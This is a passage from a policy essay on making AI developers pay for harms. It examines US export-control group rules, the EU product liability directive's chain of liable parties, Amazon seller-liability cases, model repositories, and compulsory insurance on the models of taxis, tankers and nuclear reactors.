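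The rule was in force for six weeks before the government suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then the older test applies, which covers listed entities and any parts of them that are not legally distinct, such as branches (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A listed company can therefore set up a new subsidiary that is not automatically restricted, though passing technology on to the parent would still require a licence.

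The Affiliates Rule burdened exporters, who had to investigate the owners of their foreign customers. It took effect at once, and Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that this was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership information. But the government suspended it for diplomatic reasons after six weeks, which is too short a time to judge whether it worked.

The same bureau has since adopted a narrower rule that covers the whole corporate group. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese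 developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The new rule relies on a presumption as well. American regulations already presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the bureau has now given manufacturers fewer ways to do so for designers it has not approved. The rule's group test still depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A developer that moved its entire head office out of China, as Manus did before the rule existed, might fall outside the test, but one that only registered a subsidiary abroad would still be covered.

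## Making the supply chain and insurers pay

A rule that covers a whole corporate group still leaves victims unpaid if the entire group is abroad or insolvent. Legislators can address this by making an insurer pay, or a business that helped bring the product to market. The developer's legal form then matters much less, as long as that other party is within a court's jurisdiction and has money.

### The EU's ladder of liable parties

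The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which updates the Union's product liability rules, makes several kinds of business strictly liable for a defective product. It covers software that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. A victim can claim from:

1. the manufacturer, which includes anyone who develops the product, has it made or sells it under their own name;
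2. the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product;
3. the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is based outside the EU;
4. a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs, addresses or dispatches goods for others, if the product has no importer or representative in the EU;
5. a distributor, if the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked;
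6. an online platform where consumers buy from traders, on the same condition, if it made the product look like its own or like that of a trader under its control.

If nobody on this list is liable or able to pay, a member state may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), a reply to parliamentary questions, explains that the ladder should give victims an enforceable claim as often as possible, even against products from outside the EU. Businesses that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can pursue the one with the most money. Article 15 stops them from limiting their liability to the victim by contract, and national law cannot cap it either. They owe the full sum even if a third party contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who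 exploited a weakness in the product.

### A household app built on an offshore model

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells an app that controls household appliances. The app relies on a general-purpose model that a developer in Singapore runs on its own servers. A fault in the model leaves a customer's oven on overnight, starting a fire that injures her.

She can sue the Lisbon company as the manufacturer, as with the toy company in the earlier example. She could still do so if another firm had written the whole app and the Lisbon company had only added its brand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this applies to any business that sells an AI agent under its own name.

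The customer still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the fire. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the Lisbon company to disclose the evidence it holds, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. But the Lisbon company may not have the developer's test results. The European Union's directive has a second presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove because of their technical complexity. In those cases, the customer has to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. Under recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

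The Singapore developer, as the maker of the component, is also liable for the whole sum, but collecting from it could be hard. The Lisbon company would probably pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer. It therefore has a reason to ask the developer for a guarantee or proof of insurance before signing a contract, terms that an ordinary customer could never negotiate. The ladder can thus put pressure on an offshore developer that no European court could reach directly.

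If the Lisbon company has only €20,000, the customer needs someone else to sue. The representative the developer normally has to appoint under the AI Act does not pay the Act's fines, but it could be liable under the product liability rules. Those rules define an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer, and recital 37 mentions representatives appointed under other EU laws. No court has decided whether a representative under the AI Act qualifies. If it does, the representative takes on a large financial risk, and a careful firm would accept the job only from a developer with good insurance.

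A less careful developer could set up a Dublin company with €1 of capital as its representative. This would protect businesses that come later in the directive's order of liability, such as distributors. A distributor escapes liability by naming a liable business in the EU, and the directive does not require that business to be solvent. The customer would then have two or three defendants in Europe but still collect almost nothing. No developer is known to have done this, but the directive's text seems to allow it.

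The duty to appoint a representative is also easy to ignore. The Dutch government admits that manufacturers of ordinary goods often breach similar duties under product safety law. It wants to make it easier for regulators to hold representatives to account, perhaps through a mandatory register, possibly combined with certification.

### Downloads, bad advice and lost money

If the customer had downloaded the app directly from the Singapore developer's website, there might have been no separate importer to sue. The directive defines an importer as whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. The developer would have done that itself, and the customer would only have used the app. A download also needs no warehouse or parcel, so the rule on fulfilment providers would be unlikely to help.

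An app store might count as a distributor, or as a platform that has to name a liable business. German legal scholars differ on how much the platform rule adds. Wagner (2025) thinks the EU's rules on user content still largely protect online marketplaces, blogs and search engines. In a statement to the German parliament, Martin Schmidt-Kessel calls the extension to platforms significant and argues for a fairly low threshold, because a platform is liable only if it also fails to name someone else. An app store that reviews apps, takes the payment and shows its own brand throughout would be a good test of the two views.

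The directive may also exclude much of what chatbots do, because it treats AI systems as products but does not treat information as one. The EU's top court held in 2021 that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner concludes that product liability would not cover an app that spreads false information about edible mushrooms. A victim could argue that software produces a chatbot's answer while running, whereas an article is stored content. Recital 13, under which software can cause damage "through its execution", supports this argument. Until a court decides, a person harmed by following a chatbot's dangerous advice has a weaker claim than a person harmed because the chatbot left their oven on.

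Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination, breaches of privacy or data used for work. A hospital has no claim under these rules if an AI agent deletes its records, and neither does a customer whose agent sends his savings to a fraudster. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear such losses themselves if they gave an agent their login details.

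Victims can still claim for financial losses under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. The AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025 would have made fault easier to prove. According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Such an act would help with harm done before any product reaches the market, such as a break-in by an agent during a test.

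### Late national laws

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

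Germany has since joined the states that finished. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft, and its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

If a state is late to implement the new directive, its courts will have to keep applying laws based on the 1985 directive, interpreted in line with the new one as far as possible. Those older laws already make importers liable, but they do not mention software, fulfilment providers or online platforms. A developer could therefore face slightly less liability in one country than in another for a while. But it could hardly plan around this, because where its customers are matters more than where it is based, and the delay should be temporary.

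Some differences may last longer. Denmark wants to keep its rule that distributors can escape liability by proving they did not make the product dangerous. Finland and Sweden propose wording that might make the presumptions easier for victims to use. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits such variations.

The new rules could still cover older chatbots. Under recital 40, a product counts as reaching the market again when its developer changes it substantially through an update, or when an AI system changes substantially by continuing to learn. A developer that replaces the model behind an existing app in 2027 could therefore bring the whole app under the directive.

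### Amazon and the sellers nobody could find

American courts have faced the problem of unreachable sellers in lawsuits involving Amazon. Other businesses, many of them overseas, sell much of what people buy there. They pay Amazon to list their goods and often to store and deliver them.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar from one such seller, The Furry Gang. In 2015 the collar's ring broke, and the lead sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com* (2019), a federal appeal court held by two to one that Amazon itself counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law, although it had never owned the collar. The court considered four things:

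- whether Amazon was the only business in the chain that the victim could sue;
- whether liability would encourage it to make products safer;
- whether it was better placed than customers to keep dangerous goods out of circulation;
- whether it could spread the cost, for example through its fees.

It answered yes to all four. But the full court set the ruling aside to rehear the case, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could rule on the state's law.

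California's courts have gone further. Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. The seller, a Hong Kong company using another name, did not defend the case. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), an appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stood between the seller and the buyer at every stage. It had stored the battery, taken the payment and sent the parcel in its own packaging. The next year, in *Loomis v. Amazon.com*, another California court reached the same result for a hoverboard that Amazon had never handled, because the seller had shipped it directly to the customer.

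Texas took the opposite view. A toddler was badly injured after swallowing a battery from a remote control, which her family had bought through Amazon from a seller that never answered the lawsuit. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that only a business that gives up legal title to a product counts as its seller. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote control, but it was not strictly liable because the title had passed from the overseas seller to the buyer. Under that rule, a company can avoid strict liability by drafting its contracts so that it never owns the goods, an approach similar to Uber's claim to be a booking agent.

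A regulator has since tried to make Amazon responsible for recalls. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that it had stored and shipped for other sellers. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that did not sound an alarm and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. The law exempts firms that solely store or transport goods, but the commission found that Amazon did much more. Its final order in January 2025 required Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March, arguing that it was only a logistics provider and that the commission's structure was unconstitutional.

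### What this means for repositories and cloud companies

Like Amazon, a model repository may be the only business that a victim can find. Someone may upload a dangerous model under a pseudonym, but the platform that hosts it has an address, staff and money. It can also stop further downloads by removing the model. However, it usually charges nothing for a download and earns nothing from the particular model, so it would be harder to argue that it sold the product or could spread the cost through its fees.

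American repositories can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. Section 230 did not protect Amazon from strict liability for physical goods in *Oberdorf* or *Bolger*, but a repository has a better argument than Amazon did, because the model is content that a user uploaded. No court appears to have decided whether that argument succeeds for a model's weights.

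European law protects repositories as well. The product liability rules cover platforms only if consumers can make contracts with traders there, and a hobbyist who gives a model away is not a trader. Hosts can lose their general protection if they learn of illegal material on their servers and do not act quickly. A victim or regulator could therefore get a model taken down more easily than get the repository to pay.

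The law may treat a cloud company's various services differently. A company that only rents out computers resembles the owner of a warehouse, who does not choose what the tenants make. In the EU, a cloud company that sells a chatbot under its own brand is the manufacturer, regardless of who trained the model. Cloud companies also offer catalogues of other developers' models, which they run on their own machines and bill customers for using. A court that followed *Bolger* could hold the company responsible for such a service, while one that followed the Texas rule in *McMillan* would look for a transfer of title. The Texas rule does not fit these catalogues well, because most software companies license their products rather than sell them.

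Wagner and Schmidt-Kessel also disagree about cloud storage in the EU. Wagner reads recital 17 as excluding firms that provide internet access or storage space. Schmidt-Kessel replies that the recital mentions only internet access and concerns a different question from liability for faulty software. He would therefore hold a storage company liable if its own software destroyed a customer's private data. Neither position makes the company responsible for every model its customers run.

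If repositories were fully liable for the models they host, the largest might remove anything from an unknown developer, because they host millions of models and could not test them all. A milder approach, modelled on the EU's rule for distributors, would make a repository liable only if it could not name a developer whom victims could sue. It would then need to check who was uploading a model but not how safe the model was. This would help victims identify a defendant, though that defendant might still have no money.

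### Insurance for taxis, tankers and reactors

Governments can also forbid an activity unless someone has guaranteed payment in advance. This is a licensing rule that supports a liability rule, and it has long been used in industries where operators may have few assets.

Ride-hailing created such a problem because most drivers own little. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. Uber said he had not been providing services because he was waiting for a ride request. California responded with a law that, since July 2015, has required $1 million of insurance cover from the moment a driver accepts a trip until the passenger leaves the car. A lower amount applies while the driver waits with the app on. The company's policy must pay if the driver's own insurance does not.

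This largely solved the problem of drivers without assets, for losses up to the required amount. Nobody had to decide whether Uber provided transport, because the duty to insure depends on the trip. But legislators can reduce the protection later. In January 2026 California cut the cover for people in a ride-hailing car hit by an uninsured driver from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. An insurer can also run out of money. American Transit, which insured most of New York City's taxis and ride-hailing cars, reported losses of more than $700 million in 2024 and was insolvent.

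Many oil tanker owners hold each ship through a separate company, which is closer to how AI developers might use subsidiaries. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Most large ships now need a certificate from the US Coast Guard showing that their owners or operators can pay up to the Act's limit on liability. Victims can claim directly against the insurer or other guarantor, and the Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship that has no certificate.

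The associations that insured most of the world's ships refused to give these guarantees because they did not want claimants to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that oil deliveries would stop. Shortly before the deadline at the end of 1994, new specialist firms began to sell the guarantees, and deliveries continued. Owners still use single-ship companies, but these no longer prevent victims from collecting up to the liability limit. Above the limit, an owner's thin capital can still prevent them from collecting. The limit for a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons is about $250 million under the figures set in 2023, whereas Exxon spent roughly $2 billion cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez*. A fund financed by a tax on oil covers part of the difference.

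The Coast Guard can enforce this rule because a tanker has to enter an American port, whatever flag it flies. A model can reach American users without passing any official. A government that required AI insurance would need someone else to check for it, perhaps the app stores, payment firms and cloud companies that commercial developers depend on. None of them could check a model that people share directly.

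Nuclear power has the most elaborate scheme. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, paid in yearly instalments. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that total, and Congress has to decide what to do about any remaining damage. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims need not work out which company was at fault.

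The Act did not stop operators from using companies with few assets. In 2002 the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics reported that a growing number of reactors belonged to limited liability companies that owned little else, beneath several layers of holding companies. But the other operators pay most of the compensation for an accident, so it does not depend on the wealth of the company that had the accident, and operators have a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. The main weakness is the cap on compensation. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, several times what the American pool could pay.

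Oil and gas wells in Texas provide better evidence of how such rules affect behaviour. From 2001 the state required operators to post bonds or similar security before drilling. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found what the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. Small firms caused substantially less environmental damage after the change and also produced less, while most large firms, which could not have escaped their debts through bankruptcy anyway, hardly changed.

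### How much cover is enough?

In the earlier example, a subsidiary with $100 million would not spend $5 million to cut the probability of a $1 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, because it would save only $0.8 million in expected liability.

Now suppose the law requires the subsidiary to buy an amount of cover, K. The insurer pays first and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The subsidiary still has $100 million after buying the policy, and loses it if the damage exceeds the cover. If the insurer can see whether the subsidiary has taken the precaution and adjusts the premium, the precaution saves

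0.008 × (K + $100 million),

up to a maximum of $8 million, since the harm is never more than $1 billion. The saving exceeds $5 million once K is above $525 million.

| Required cover | Saving on the premium | Saving on the subsidiary's own losses | Does it spend the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0.8 million | No |
| $500 million | $4 million | $0.8 million | No |
| $600 million | $4.8 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
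| $1 billion | $8 million | None | Yes |

With full cover, the subsidiary pays $5 million for the precaution and $2 million for insurance. A rich, careful parent would bear the same cost, so moving the model into a subsidiary no longer saves anything.

If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the subsidiary takes it. Full cover then leaves the subsidiary with no financial reason to be careful, which is even worse than having no insurance. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance could have this effect. Insurance would still compensate victims, and the subsidiary would have to pay a $10 million premium before entering the business, so it would drop projects that earn less than that.

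Most real cases would lie between these extremes. With $1 billion of cover, the precaution pays for itself if the premium falls by at least $5 million, which is 62.5 per cent of the full $8 million. The insurer must therefore be able to tell careful developers from careless ones fairly well, though it does not need perfect information.

### Will insurers cover AI?

Recent evidence suggests that insurers will cover some AI risks, but on a much smaller scale than in the example. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

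A month later the newspaper reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general business policies. The wording is optional, so we cannot infer from its availability how many policies contain it.

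Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million customers can predict its costs well. But if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium.

Other firms now insure AI products. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to sell policies at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that pay when an AI product performs badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover to developers that pass its safety tests, and the voice software company ElevenLabs announced such a policy in February 2026. The tests are an attempt to observe developers' precautions. If insurers cannot observe them, compulsory cover could make developers less careful. But the new policies' limits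 are only in the tens of millions of dollars, and it is too early to know whether the tests predict accidents.

The tanker guarantees show that insurers may refuse to cover a risk until the law creates a market for that cover. Insurers may also need government help, as they did with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) recommends a similar approach for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance.

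The EU has left insurance to the market. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission never proposed it. The EU's product liability directive does not require insurance either, though Article 20 requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether businesses can get it. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies exclude the new risks or apply only in certain countries.

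### The cost to small and open developers

Compulsory insurance could shut small developers out of the market. A university group or a start-up cannot pay the same premium as Google, and an insurer may refuse to quote for a developer with no record. Developers that publish their models' weights face a particular difficulty because they give up control of the model and have no price to raise to cover the premium. Large companies might welcome compulsory insurance as protection against competitors.

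The Texas wells suggest that some of this effect is desirable. A firm that can survive only if others pay for its accidents is not really cheaper than its rivals. But the argument is weaker for open models, because their developers receive only a small part of the benefit. If researchers and businesses gain $50 million from a free model and its developer earns nothing, even a $100,000 premium may stop the developer from releasing it.

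Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring insurance only for models capable of very large harm, or only from businesses that earn money from a model. Under the second option, a toy company that sells a talking doll would insure the doll, but the volunteers who published the model inside it would not need a policy. The EU's product liability rules take a similar approach to free software.

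Each concession also gives developers a reason to try to qualify for it. A developer just above a threshold for compulsory insurance might train a slightly smaller model, and a commercial group might try to publish through a body that earns nothing. A rule based on who earns money from a model also fails when nobody does. If a criminal uses a free model to attack a hospital, there may be no business in the supply chain that could be made to pay, and requiring the developer to insure would help only if the authorities could find the developer before the attack. Public compensation might then be the hospital's only source of money, but it would leave taxpayers with the cost and give developers no reason to take more care.
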